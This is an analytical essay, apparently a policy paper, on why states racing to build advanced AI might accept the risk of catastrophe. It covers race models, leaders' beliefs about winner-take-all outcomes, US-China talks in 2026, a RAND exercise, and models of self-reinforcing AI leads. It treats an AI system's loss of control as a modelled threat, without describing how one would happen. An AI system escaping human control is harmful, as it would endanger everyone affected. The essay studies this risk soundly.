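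Tan's formula gives the opposite result for a state that thinks its own system is safer. If the percentages were reversed, the laggard would gain 370 by deploying first, and a worse disaster would give it more reason to do so. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium. A losing government that trusts its own engineers more than the leader's could therefore treat the danger of AI as a reason to hurry. If both governments believed their own system was safer, at least one of them would be wrong.

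*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025), an earlier draft of the same paper, does discuss the laggard. If reliable inspections showed that the leader was about to deploy AGI, the laggard might launch an unfinished system in self-defence. Inspections could therefore calm the race early on but make its end more dangerous. Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, would do little to slow the race, because it would change only beliefs about D. But by the formula for unequal safety, a warning shot should restrain a laggard that knows its system is riskier than the leader's.

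A penalty that fell only on the first state to deploy would not cancel out. Tan proposes creating one by making that state liable for the harm, the reverse of limited liability. This might work for companies, but a state that had just won a decisive strategic advantage could ignore its liability, just as it could ignore a promise to share the prize. Tan admits that nobody could enforce the penalty after an extinction but thinks it would still deter states beforehand. It is hard to see why it would if they know they will never face it.

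The Lowy Institute essay on the nuclear fallacy gives a different reason for racing, which is that states will accept a high risk of catastrophe because they see guaranteed defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse. This argument rests on how bad defeat is and doesn't depend on the disaster cancelling out. It is less convincing for a government that thinks extinction is far worse than subordination, because that government would probably place a high value on losing compared with catastrophe.

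### If the rival will cause the disaster anyway

A laggard that expects the leader to race has some reason to think its own restraint won't prevent a disaster. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the laggard's choice hardly affects the danger when the leader races. At a gap of 0.3, racing instead of pausing raises the chance of a disaster from 14.8% to 15% and the laggard's chance of winning from 1.1% to 4.7%. The laggard therefore races unless C is above about 17.8, compared with 3.9 when the leader pauses.

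In the same model, however, a leader that far ahead prefers to pause, whatever the laggard does. The higher limit applies only if the laggard wrongly expects the leader to race or the leader makes a mistake.

The argument also fails if each state's system is a separate danger. If the leader's system has a 15% chance of causing a disaster and the laggard adds another system with the same independent risk, the total rises to almost 28%. The highest cost of a disaster at which the laggard still races, with W at 1 and a gap of 0.3, is then very different:

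| Leader's choice | Only the winner's system can cause a disaster | Every racing state's system can |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Races | 17.8 | 0.2 |

A reckless leader makes the laggard more reckless if only the winner's system is dangerous. But if both systems are dangerous, the laggard has even less reason to race against a reckless leader than against a careful one, because racing would add a lot of risk and barely improve its chances of winning.

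Katzke and Futerman give a similar example about the state that is ahead in the race. In it, the United States thinks building superintelligence has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will build, because 10% is less than 20%. Suppose instead that loss of control is worse than domination, and that China's system would also have a 10% chance of escaping control. If the only aim is to avoid harm, the United States should refrain if loss of control is more than 2.25 times as bad as domination. The argument that a rival will build anyway is a good reason to gamble only if the rival is very likely to build, or if domination is nearly as bad as loss of control.

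### Doubting or discounting the disaster

A government can agree that a disaster would be far worse than defeat and still gamble because it doesn't expect one. For the laggard in the main example, with the winner taking everything and the leader pausing, racing pays when

q × (1 + C) < 0.74

Here q is the chance that the laggard's system causes a disaster if it wins, and racing gives the same boost whatever q is. The laggard races when C is below 3.9 if it thinks q is 15%, below 13.8 if it thinks q is 5%, and below 73 if it thinks q is 1%. Persuading a government that AI could be catastrophic may therefore change little if its advisers also say the chance is tiny.

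The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, after its physicists had concluded that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. The decision shows that people can take a danger worse than defeat seriously and still proceed once they think it is unlikely enough. It was not a losing state's gamble, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier. For advanced AI, nobody has a calculation that could settle the likelihood of catastrophe in the same way, and a government under pressure could choose the experts whose estimates it prefers.

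Roussel and colleagues think states are coming to see loss of control as more costly. They point to the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, which more than 30,000 people signed, and to the government institutes for AI safety that followed. This is evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't separate how likely people think a disaster is from how bad they think it would be. It is also weak evidence of how a government would weigh the danger if it thought it was losing.

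Leaders may also care less about a disaster because it would come later. Suppose victory would bring benefits at once, while a disaster with a cost of 8 would follow ten years later. A government that discounts future costs by 10% a year would count its cost as about 3.1 today, low enough for the laggard to race. Roussel and colleagues note that their model treats each country as a single rational actor, whereas an American governing party must also consider a presidential election every four years. A leader who expects to be out of office before the disaster arrives may give it even less weight.

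## Whether governments believe the first to advanced AI wins for good

How willing a losing state is to gamble depends on what its leaders think defeat would bring. The race models treat the value of losing as a known number, but in a real government a few people must estimate it with little evidence. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A state might attack its rival's AI projects because it feared they would make a disarming strike on its nuclear weapons possible, even if no AI system could do so.

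### Four beliefs behind a total defeat

A safe defeat would look almost worthless only to a government that held four beliefs:

- **Nearness:** advanced AI will arrive soon.
- **Priority:** the state that gets it first will gain a large advantage.
- **Permanence:** that advantage will last.
- **Domination:** the rival would use the advantage to control other states.

If advanced AI is decades away, the laggard has time to catch up through ordinary work. If arriving first brings little advantage, the laggard loses little by coming second. If the advantage is large but brief, the laggard has a few bad years and then recovers. If the advantage lasts but the rival only wants to get richer, the laggard ends up weaker but independent, as most countries already are.

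The atomic bomb shows that the first state to build a powerful technology can gain a large advantage without winning for good. The United States gained such an advantage when it built the bomb in 1945, but it did not use its monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb four years later.

Doubts about the four beliefs add up quickly. Suppose a government values a safe defeat at 0 if all four are true and at 0.9 if any is false, and is equally confident in each belief, assuming the ones before it are true. The last column below applies to the laggard that is one unit behind and considering an untested design.

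| Confidence in each belief | Chance that all four are true | Value of losing (L) | Highest disaster risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.84 | 2.6% |
| 80% | 41% | 0.53 | 10% |
| 95% | 81% | 0.17 | 29% |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 49% |

A government that was certain of the first three beliefs, but only half sure that its rival would try to dominate it, would accept a disaster risk of about 13%. The figure of 0.9 is generous, because even a short period of dominance could do lasting harm, and the laggard would accept more risk if the figure were lower. Still, a government can think each belief is likely and have good reason to be careful. Evidence that leaders want to win is therefore weak evidence that they would gamble, since it mostly concerns priority.

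### What American leaders have claimed

American leaders think they are ahead. After meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in November 2026, President Donald Trump said that the United States was leading in AI "by a lot", according to *Bessent*, an article in *The Epoch Times* (Frudd 2026). American leaders' beliefs could still lead them to gamble if they came to think that China had overtaken the United States, as the US Air Force wrongly thought the Soviet Union had in the missile race. Those beliefs could also matter if they led Chinese leaders to think that losing would be fatal.

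In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which lists more than 90 federal actions. Its introduction describes a race for global dominance in AI and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. A country wins such a race by getting other people to use its technology, and it has to keep doing so. The plan does not predict that the first country to reach AGI will stay ahead permanently. It also compares the contest to the space race, which suggests a fairly mild defeat, since the Soviet Union remained a superpower for two decades after losing the race to the Moon in 1969.

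Critics have read more into the plan. *Beyond the Space Race*, a commentary by Burrows for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, traces the idea of an AI race to "winner-takes-all capitalism". That reasonably describes the plan's title, but the plan's text mainly supports the belief that being ahead matters a great deal.

Trump came closer to a winner-take-all claim at a press conference on 20 November 2026, when he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for "super intelligence", but his administration now uses the term for AI in general, so he may not have meant a system far more capable than people. He didn't explain what the winner would win, or for how long. On the same day his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States was ahead and "must stay ahead". This suggests that the country could still lose its lead, and Bessent gave no sign that he expected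 the lead to become safe at some point.

Vice President JD Vance raised the possibility of domination more directly in a May 2025 interview with *The New York Times*. He said he did not know whether the United States could pause AI development if it became dangerous, because Americans might find themselves enslaved to AI under Chinese control if China carried on. Vance put this as a question, but a government that was sure of it would see almost no value in a safe defeat.

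Other officials have been more doubtful about a runaway winner. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's leading adviser on AI, dismissed predictions that one model would improve itself and leave the others behind, pointing out that the best companies' models were performing at similar levels. Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Joe Biden on AI, said in March 2025 that AGI might arrive within a few years and that American security depended on staying in the lead. Neither claim amounts to saying that the first country to build AGI would win permanently.

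Analysts outside government can blur the same distinction. Späth's *The Great AI Game* (2026), a paper for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. It also finds that openly available models have consistently closed the gap with the best ones within months, which fits poorly with a permanent advantage.

Decisions about chip exports may be better evidence of what governments believe than speeches are. The Trump administration restricts China's access to the most advanced chips but has allowed some sales under licence, including Nvidia's H200 processors, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In November 2026 Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips, and that China would make its own if it couldn't buy them. Howard Lutnick, his commerce secretary, has favoured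 sales, while Bessent has taken a harder line on China, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

If the whole cabinet believed that the first country to reach AGI would permanently dominate the others, it would probably not sell its main competitor hardware that could help it get there. Officials may allow the sales because they think they keep China dependent on American suppliers, or because they care more about the money. But the sales make it hard to believe that everyone in the administration holds all four beliefs with much confidence.

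### What China's plans suggest

If American leaders are right that the United States is ahead, then China is behind and its leaders' beliefs matter more. China's official plans are mostly about using AI widely. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines for the AI Plus initiative, which aims to bring AI into science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The guidelines set targets of more than 70% adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but no date for building AGI.

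The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan have a similar emphasis. The Party calls on China to take the lead in industrial uses of AI and promises "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in technologies that China has struggled to make for itself, including chips, machine tools and basic software.

These texts can be read as showing that Chinese leaders see AI as a general source of economic strength to build up over many years. Brookings describes China as running several AI races at once. Chinese policy on chips also fits this reading. In 2025 regulators discouraged large Chinese technology companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed them to have. Officials worried about the chips' security and wanted to support domestic manufacturers. But a government that expected the next few years to settle the balance of power permanently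 would probably have taken every useful chip it could get.

The other reading is that China wants AGI too and either hides the aim or pursues it by a different route. The State Council said in its 2017 national AI plan that it wanted to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University argued in 2025 that the city of Wuhan's effort to embed AI throughout its industries could be an alternative path to AGI. If so, China could set targets for AI adoption and still be racing for AGI. The armed forces may also have their own priorities. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

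The published evidence fits the first reading better. Even the phrase "first-mover advantage" doesn't imply that the advantage would last, and an army that wants to decide faster may hope only to win battles. But a focus on adoption doesn't prove that Chinese leaders would find a safe defeat tolerable. American restrictions limit the computing power that Chinese companies can buy, so China may emphasise adoption partly because that is where it has the best chance of winning. Its priorities might change if chips became plentiful.

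### What public documents can reveal

Governments write public documents for an audience. The American plan had to appeal to voters, companies and Congress, all of whom may respond well to talk of a race. An official who wants a bigger budget or fewer regulations has a reason to exaggerate the danger of losing. A country that is behind has a reason to understate it if it wants to avoid stricter chip controls, because any sign that it was rushing towards a decisive weapon would help people arguing for those controls.

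China's leaders also use their plans to instruct provincial officials and state companies. They have little reason to set false targets if they want those instructions followed, so their commitment to AI adoption is probably sincere. Omissions from the plans are much less informative. American public documents from 1943 do not mention an atomic bomb, although the government was spending heavily to build one before Germany did.

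Actions are better evidence because governments have to give something up to take them, but an action rarely has a single explanation, as the chip decisions show. Records of private discussions, like the German ones from 1917, would be better still, but no comparable records about AI are public for either government. The documents of 2025 and 2026 therefore show what the two governments have told their officials and citizens to work towards, but a few people at the top may still privately expect a permanent winner.

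### The talks of September and November 2026

The two governments have started to discuss the dangers of AI. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the first round of talks in the United States in September 2026, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as part of consultations on economic and trade issues.

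At a summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to make the talks a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are nearly identical except that Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported, but the Chinese text kept the old one. Washington uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name doesn't show that either government expects a superhuman system soon.

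Trump's position on limits changed within two months. Before the September summit, he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). In November, after another meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, he announced that the two countries would adopt "joint guardrails". According to KJZZ, he did not say what they would cover or when they would apply. At the same press conference, he said that whoever wins SI wins.

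Bessent also said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA pointed out that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a similar Chinese account, reporting that Xi called for the countries to guard against safety risks together and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The two sides set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November.

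A government's willingness to talk is only weak evidence about its beliefs. A laggard that thought defeat would be total would have good reason to talk if it hoped to slow the leader down, and a leader might talk because it feared what a desperate laggard would do. Who leads the talks is slightly more informative. Each government has put a senior economic official in charge of them, which seems odd if both expect the technology to decide which of them survives.

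The dialogue could still reduce the danger. The race model that Abraham and colleagues built for RAND suggests that states will keep accelerating until they can coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks, which means that each state knows the risks, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to try to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These measures could make both governments take disaster more seriously, but they would do less to change what the lagging state expects to happen if it loses, because they don't address how the winner would use its advantage.

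### A simulated crisis in Washington

Researchers can also use exercises to study how beliefs affect decisions. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. The exercises in this series simulate meetings of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on security. Participants play the committee's members, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. They discuss what the crisis means, consider options their staffs have prepared and recommend a course to the president.

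Two Moonshots has two turns. In the first, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support after its system crosses a performance threshold that it says represents AGI. Participants therefore have to consider both that a rival might overtake them and the claim that their own side has already reached AGI.

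Participants disagreed about how seriously to take options that would help American AI but could undermine stability between the two countries. Their views depended on what they thought a first-mover advantage would consist of and lead to. Those who thought AGI would bring such an advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would require the government to bypass its normal procedures.

Participants' recommendations also depended on whether they feared defeat or catastrophe more, as the race models would predict. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended accelerating American progress or countering China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

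The participants also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether the first to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage. They treated whether it would last as an open question, which is a reason for caution. But the scenario gave them very little time to answer it, and people who thought there was little time to act made different recommendations from those who thought there was plenty.

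Everyone in a run received the same scenario, so differences between participants must have come from their prior views and experience or from the discussion. The exercise can't show that a belief in first-mover advantage caused the aggressive recommendations. People who already favoured confronting China may have adopted the belief because it supported their view. The exercise also had no comparison group that heard about a slower or smaller Chinese programme. Girven, a RAND researcher, says the purpose of the series is preparedness, not prediction. A better test of the gambling theory would randomly assign participants to be ahead or behind, and tell some of them that the winner's advantage would last and others that it would fade.

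### Planning to survive second place

Two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage is itself dangerous, because it could drive an all-out race that would seriously threaten American security. Their alternative draws on the Cold War, when the superpowers' nuclear rivalry became more stable partly because each side built weapons, such as missiles on submarines, that could survive a surprise attack. Neither side then had to fear that a single attack would leave it helpless.

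Frelinger and Mueller recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they evolve. Their goal is for the United States to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course the race takes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

In terms of the race models, this strategy would make losing less bad for the United States, which would then accept less risk to avoid second place. Unlike a promise to share the gains, it doesn't require the two governments to trust each other.

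However, Frelinger and Mueller are advising the United States, which thinks it is ahead. Greater resilience would make the United States less likely to gamble if it fell behind, but it would not directly reassure China. Chinese leaders might even see new American defences as an attempt to make a first-mover advantage permanent, since those defences would weaken China's ability to resist. China would need similar protection to feel reassured, and the United States would have to tolerate it.

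Both countries already have one such protection in their nuclear weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. A Chinese leader who agreed could expect to deter an invasion even after losing the AI race, so that leader's value of losing would be well above zero. But the protection works only while leaders believe in it. In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that a state could feel it had to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

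### How race talk could teach a rival to fear defeat

When leaders in the country that is ahead describe AI as a contest for dominance, their rivals may believe them. Chinese leaders could conclude that the United States expects a decisive advantage and plans to use it against them. They would then place less value on a safe defeat and become more willing to gamble. American officials might see the resulting rush as proof that China had been racing for dominance, and push their own companies harder.

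How much talk of dominance should change a rival's mind depends on how often governments with no plan to dominate talk the same way. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 30% chance that the United States would use a lasting lead to dominate China, and think that a government with that intention would talk about dominance 90% of the time. If they think a government without it would do so 20% of the time, hearing such talk should raise their estimate to 66%. But if they think such a government would do so 60% of the time, because the talk pleases voters and investors, their estimate should rise only to 39%. Chinese officials who follow American politics closely may therefore discount much of what they hear.

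Some evidence suggests that China and the United States learn from each other's AI plans. China's 2017 plan followed two White House reports on AI from October 2016, and analysts noticed similarities between them. American officials later cited the Chinese plan's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 as a reason for the United States to compete harder. Plans can therefore spread the idea of a race, but a government can want to lead without fearing that losing would mean permanent subjection.

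The evidence that American rhetoric has made China afraid of losing is much weaker. Burrows argues that presenting AI as a contest with clear winners and losers "amplifies fears of being left behind or dominated by others", but he doesn't measure those fears or show that they changed a Chinese decision. As an example of a reaction to American policy, he says the export controls of 2022 prompted Europe's law to support its chip industry. But the European Commission proposed that law in February 2022, eight months before the United States imposed its sweeping controls on chip sales to China.

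Chinese leaders have expressed fear of being shut out of AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected when the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers in November 2026, according to Global Times. These complaints are about access to technology, which a country would want whether or not it believed that the first to reach advanced AI would win for good.

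Export controls also make it hard to isolate the effect of what American leaders say. A Chinese official who hears that America must dominate AI, and then finds that Chinese companies can't buy the best chips, learns more from the restriction than from the speech. The controls slow China down too, which could make it more desperate or persuade it to stop trying to build the most advanced AI. If China started taking greater risks with AI, it might be responding mostly to what the United States had done, and little to what its leaders had said.

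## How the incentive changes when the gains from AI spread gradually

A state that is behind in AI has less to gain from a gamble if it would still get a large part of the benefits in second place. People in many countries might use AI much as they use electricity and computers. A state slightly behind the leader would then end up only slightly worse off, and its benefits would grow gradually as it caught up.

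### A prize that the rivals share

The numbers here are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose two states divide the gains from AI, and each state's share depends on its lead in capability:

share = Φ(lead/3)

The lead is negative for the state that is behind, and Φ is the bell-curve function from the earlier examples. Rivals that are level each receive half the gains, and a state three units behind receives 16%. The curve's width here is 3. A larger width would make the share change more slowly with the lead, and nobody knows the right width for AI.

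If a state expects to finish d units behind, with a standard deviation of σ, its expected share is

Φ(−d / √(9 + σ²))

Increasing σ from 1 to 2 raises the expected share of the laggard one unit behind only from 37.6% to 39.1%. When the winner took everything, the same gamble almost doubled the laggard's chance of winning.

Such a small gain justifies only a small risk. If a disaster is worth 0 and the whole prize is worth 1, the laggard should accept at most about a 4% risk of disaster, compared with 49% when the winner takes everything. Both figures assume that getting no share is as bad as a disaster. If getting no share were worth 0.5 instead, the limits would be about 1% and 11%.

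| Width of the curve | Expected share from playing safe | Expected share from gambling | Highest disaster risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (winner takes all) | 15.9% | 30.9% | 49% |
| 1 | 24.0% | 32.7% | 27% |
| 3 | 37.6% | 39.1% | 4% |
| 10 | 46.0% | 46.1% | 0.1% |

A government that is unsure whether the winner will take everything or the prize will be shared has to average over the two cases. If it gives a 20% chance to winner-take-all and an 80% chance to a shared prize with a width of 3, it should accept a disaster risk of up to about 11%. At even odds, the limit is 24%. Even at 20%, the winner-take-all case supplies about 70% of what the laggard gains from the wider spread, because the gamble helps so little when the prize is shared. A government persuaded that AI will probably spread gradually may therefore still accept nearly three times as much disaster risk as one that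 is certain of it.

Sharing the prize also does less to restrain a state that is far behind, because the S-shaped curve flattens near zero and a further setback would reduce the state's share only slightly. A state four units behind would accept a 23% risk of disaster, again assuming that getting no share is as bad as a disaster.

### Straight lines and diminishing returns

Variance has no value when the payoff is a straight line, because good and bad surprises cancel out. Any risk of disaster, or any loss of average progress, then makes the gamble bad. The middle of the shared-prize curve is almost straight, so the laggard one unit behind gains little from gambling.

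Some benefits of AI may not depend on a state's rank. A hospital that uses AI to diagnose cancer earlier helps its patients even if another country has a better hospital. If a state puts AI to its most valuable uses first, each further improvement will probably be worth less than the one before.

Suppose the value a state gets from AI equals the square root of its AI capability. A state with a capability of 64 gets a value of 8. If it takes a bet with even odds of leaving it at 36 or 100, it gets either 6 or 10, which is still 8 on average. The bet raises its average capability from 64 to 68 but brings no expected benefit. A bet of the same size does more harm to a state with less capability, because the curve bends more sharply there. With diminishing returns, the laggard should therefore be more cautious than the leader.

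The choice between these curves depends on how quickly a lead turns into wealth and military power, and how quickly rivals can copy it.

### Lessons from machine tools and electricity

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that states have usually gained more from spreading a major technology than from inventing it. He contrasts this with the idea that a state rises by dominating a new industry and collecting the profits. In his theory, the state that pulls ahead is the one that most widely adopts general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which improve productivity in many industries but take decades to do so.

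In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals and German scientists made many of the important discoveries, but it was the United States that overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits American success at spreading machine tools through one industry after another, helped by large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan led parts of the electronics industry but did not overtake the United States, which used computers more widely.

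If AI follows this pattern, a lagging state's best chance of catching up is to train engineers and help its companies use existing AI. That is slow but fairly predictable, so the state has a good alternative to gambling. It could also win without building the most advanced system. China's AI Plus targets fit this strategy because they emphasize adoption, although Ding has argued elsewhere that China is weaker at spreading technologies than at inventing them.

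It may not be clear which state is behind. Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* describes five races between the United States and China, including the race to AGI and races to bring AI into national security organisations and into the economy. Kahl and Mitre think the United States has a narrow lead in the race to AGI and a more precarious position in the other four. They point out that China installs more industrial robots than any other country, and expect victory to depend on who uses AI most effectively. A state that is behind in one race and ahead in another has a lead to protect as well as a gap to close.

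Ding's evidence comes from a few historical cases, and military power may not follow the same rule as economic growth. The atomic bomb changed the balance of power without spreading through the economy. A state might likewise gain an advantage from a single military use of AI, such as finding an enemy's submarines, before AI had changed its economy.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the invention of new AI methods from the later work of building useful products, getting people to adopt them and reorganising the economy around them. Progress in the laboratory can be very fast while the later stages take decades, because those stages depend on how quickly people and institutions can change. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings and working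 methods around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

Gradual gains from AI weaken the belief that being first brings a large advantage. If the leader needs twenty years to get the full benefit of a system, a rival that builds a similar one two years later has lost little.

The argument depends on which kind of diffusion is slow. Slow adoption inside the leader's economy gives the laggard time to catch up, but slow diffusion from the leader to the laggard preserves the lead. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly discuss the first kind. Späth's finding that openly available models catch up with the best ones within months is evidence about the second, and on both counts the laggard seems to be in a fairly good position. That could change if the leading companies stopped releasing their best systems, because rivals couldn't easily copy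 them without being able to use them.

### How a lead could feed on itself

Past leads may have faded because the technology did little to help its owner stay ahead. AI could be different if a better system helps to build its successor, or if the money it earns pays for more chips than a rival can afford. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models both possibilities. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that grows through economic feedback until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter. Such a lead doesn't require military domination, and the report leaves open whether it would result in it.

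The model follows three gaps between a leader and a follower: x in the quality of their AI, z in how widely they use it, and h in the hardware available to run it. After the leader's initial advantages have faded, the gaps change according to

dx/dt = λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = μ·y + λh·h

Here y is the gap in income, and all the gaps are in logarithms, so zero means the two sides are equal. The terms work as follows:

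- The λ terms show what each gap does if left alone. A negative value means that the follower catches up, and −0.14 would halve the gap in about five years. A positive λx means that better AI speeds up AI research enough for the quality gap to widen by itself.
- β is how much a country improves its AI by using it, and ρ is how much better AI encourages wider use.
- μ is how strongly extra income leads to more hardware.
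- τ is how strongly a shortage of hardware holds back use.

When hardware is plentiful, the gaps close only if λx + λz is negative and

λx × λz > β × ρ

In one of Sytsma's examples, progress stalls. Both λ terms are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The product of the λ terms (0.0625) is greater than βρ (0.005), so the gaps close, eventually halving about every four years. In another, both λ terms are −0.2, but β and ρ are 0.9. The product of the λ terms (0.04) is now less than βρ (0.81), so the gaps eventually double about every year, although the follower would catch up quickly if the feedback stopped. A chip shortage slows this widening but doesn't stop it. If μ is 0.1 and λh is −0.2, the leader spends enough of its extra income on hardware for the gaps to keep doubling about every four and a half years.

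A state can therefore reach dominance by two routes. On the frontier route, AI speeds up its own development. On the accumulation route, a lead grows because use, income and hardware reinforce one another, even without that speed-up.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about 21% of them, the follower caught up. In 28%, the gap kept growing, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after twenty years. In the remaining 51%, the leader became at least 100 times as rich, and λx was positive in 96% of those cases.

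These percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the simulations, so they are not probabilities. The simulations drew λx uniformly between −0.3 and 0.5, which made AI research self-reinforcing in 62.5% of the draws by assumption. Sytsma acknowledges that some of the other ranges are speculative and says the results are not a forecast. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task, and it leaves out alliances and loss of control. It is more useful for showing which measurements would matter than for predicting a winner.

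In the model, gradual growth could also recreate the winner-take-all incentive. Suppose a laggard gambles today, the resulting gap doubles three times, and the two states then divide the gains using the shared-prize curve. Any gap today will be eight times as large by then, so the curve is in effect eight times as steep. A laggard one unit behind should then accept a disaster risk of up to 44%. If the gap halves three times instead, the limit is below 0.01%. A smooth payoff at the end is therefore reassuring only if leads tend to shrink before the gains are divided.

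Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, made a similar argument in his 2019 essay *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage*. He pointed out that progress can be continuous and still be fast. The leader's advantage depends on how much progress fits into its head start. If AI made research ten times faster, a three-year head start would be equivalent to thirty years at the old pace, and an army with weapons thirty years ahead of its enemy's would have an enormous advantage.

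The argument works only if the head start stays roughly the same length in years while progress accelerates. A follower that can buy, steal or copy the leader's discoveries will also speed up, which may shorten the head start. But the head start could also grow, because a leader can keep its discoveries secret while learning from what others publish.

### Evidence on adoption and on AI research

People have taken up AI quickly. Anthropic (2025) reported that 40% of American employees used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023, and that the internet took about five years to reach the adoption rates AI reached in two. Anthropic sells AI, and the share of employees who use it is weak evidence of how much work it does. Anthropic also found that early use was concentrated in a few regions and a few kinds of task, as with earlier technologies.

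The economic effects are much harder to see. A 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, led by Ivan Yotzov, found that nine in ten saw no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that such evidence fits two explanations. AI may be slow to change how firms work, or firms may be in the early part of a "productivity J-curve", in which they pay for new equipment and training before they see the benefits. More capable systems may also overcome the obstacles to their adoption by learning each firm's methods on the job, in which case slow adoption in the past would be a poor guide to the future.

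For now, the survey supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Firms in the leading country have gained so little from AI that its technical lead has not yet made it much richer, and the country behind has not lost much as a result.

Whether AI research feeds on itself is a separate question. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without any more researchers or chips. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Their calculation follows a single extra point on the index:

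1. The better model makes research more productive by some percentage.
2. The efficiency of AI algorithms rises by about the same percentage. This step relies on past data, in which research inputs and efficiency both roughly tripled each year.
3. Each 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the next model's score.

Progress sustains itself if each point of AI capability leads to more than one further point, which requires each point to raise engineers' productivity by at least 15%. The economists' rough estimate is 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than a model the company released in February 2025. Over about the same period, the company's engineers went from little measurable benefit to reporting that AI made them four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, each point leads to about 0.6 of a further point, which speeds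 up progress but doesn't sustain the acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from engineers' own impressions. That would put the true feedback further below the threshold. But they think the feedback is getting stronger, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. However, shortages of chips, data and electricity could slow progress, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

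Even if AI progress did accelerate, the gains might be narrow. AI may improve fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and making software run faster. That could speed up AI research without doing much for the rest of the economy. The leader would then pull ahead in AI research while firms in both countries changed slowly. How much the laggard lost would depend largely on whether those narrow skills had military uses.

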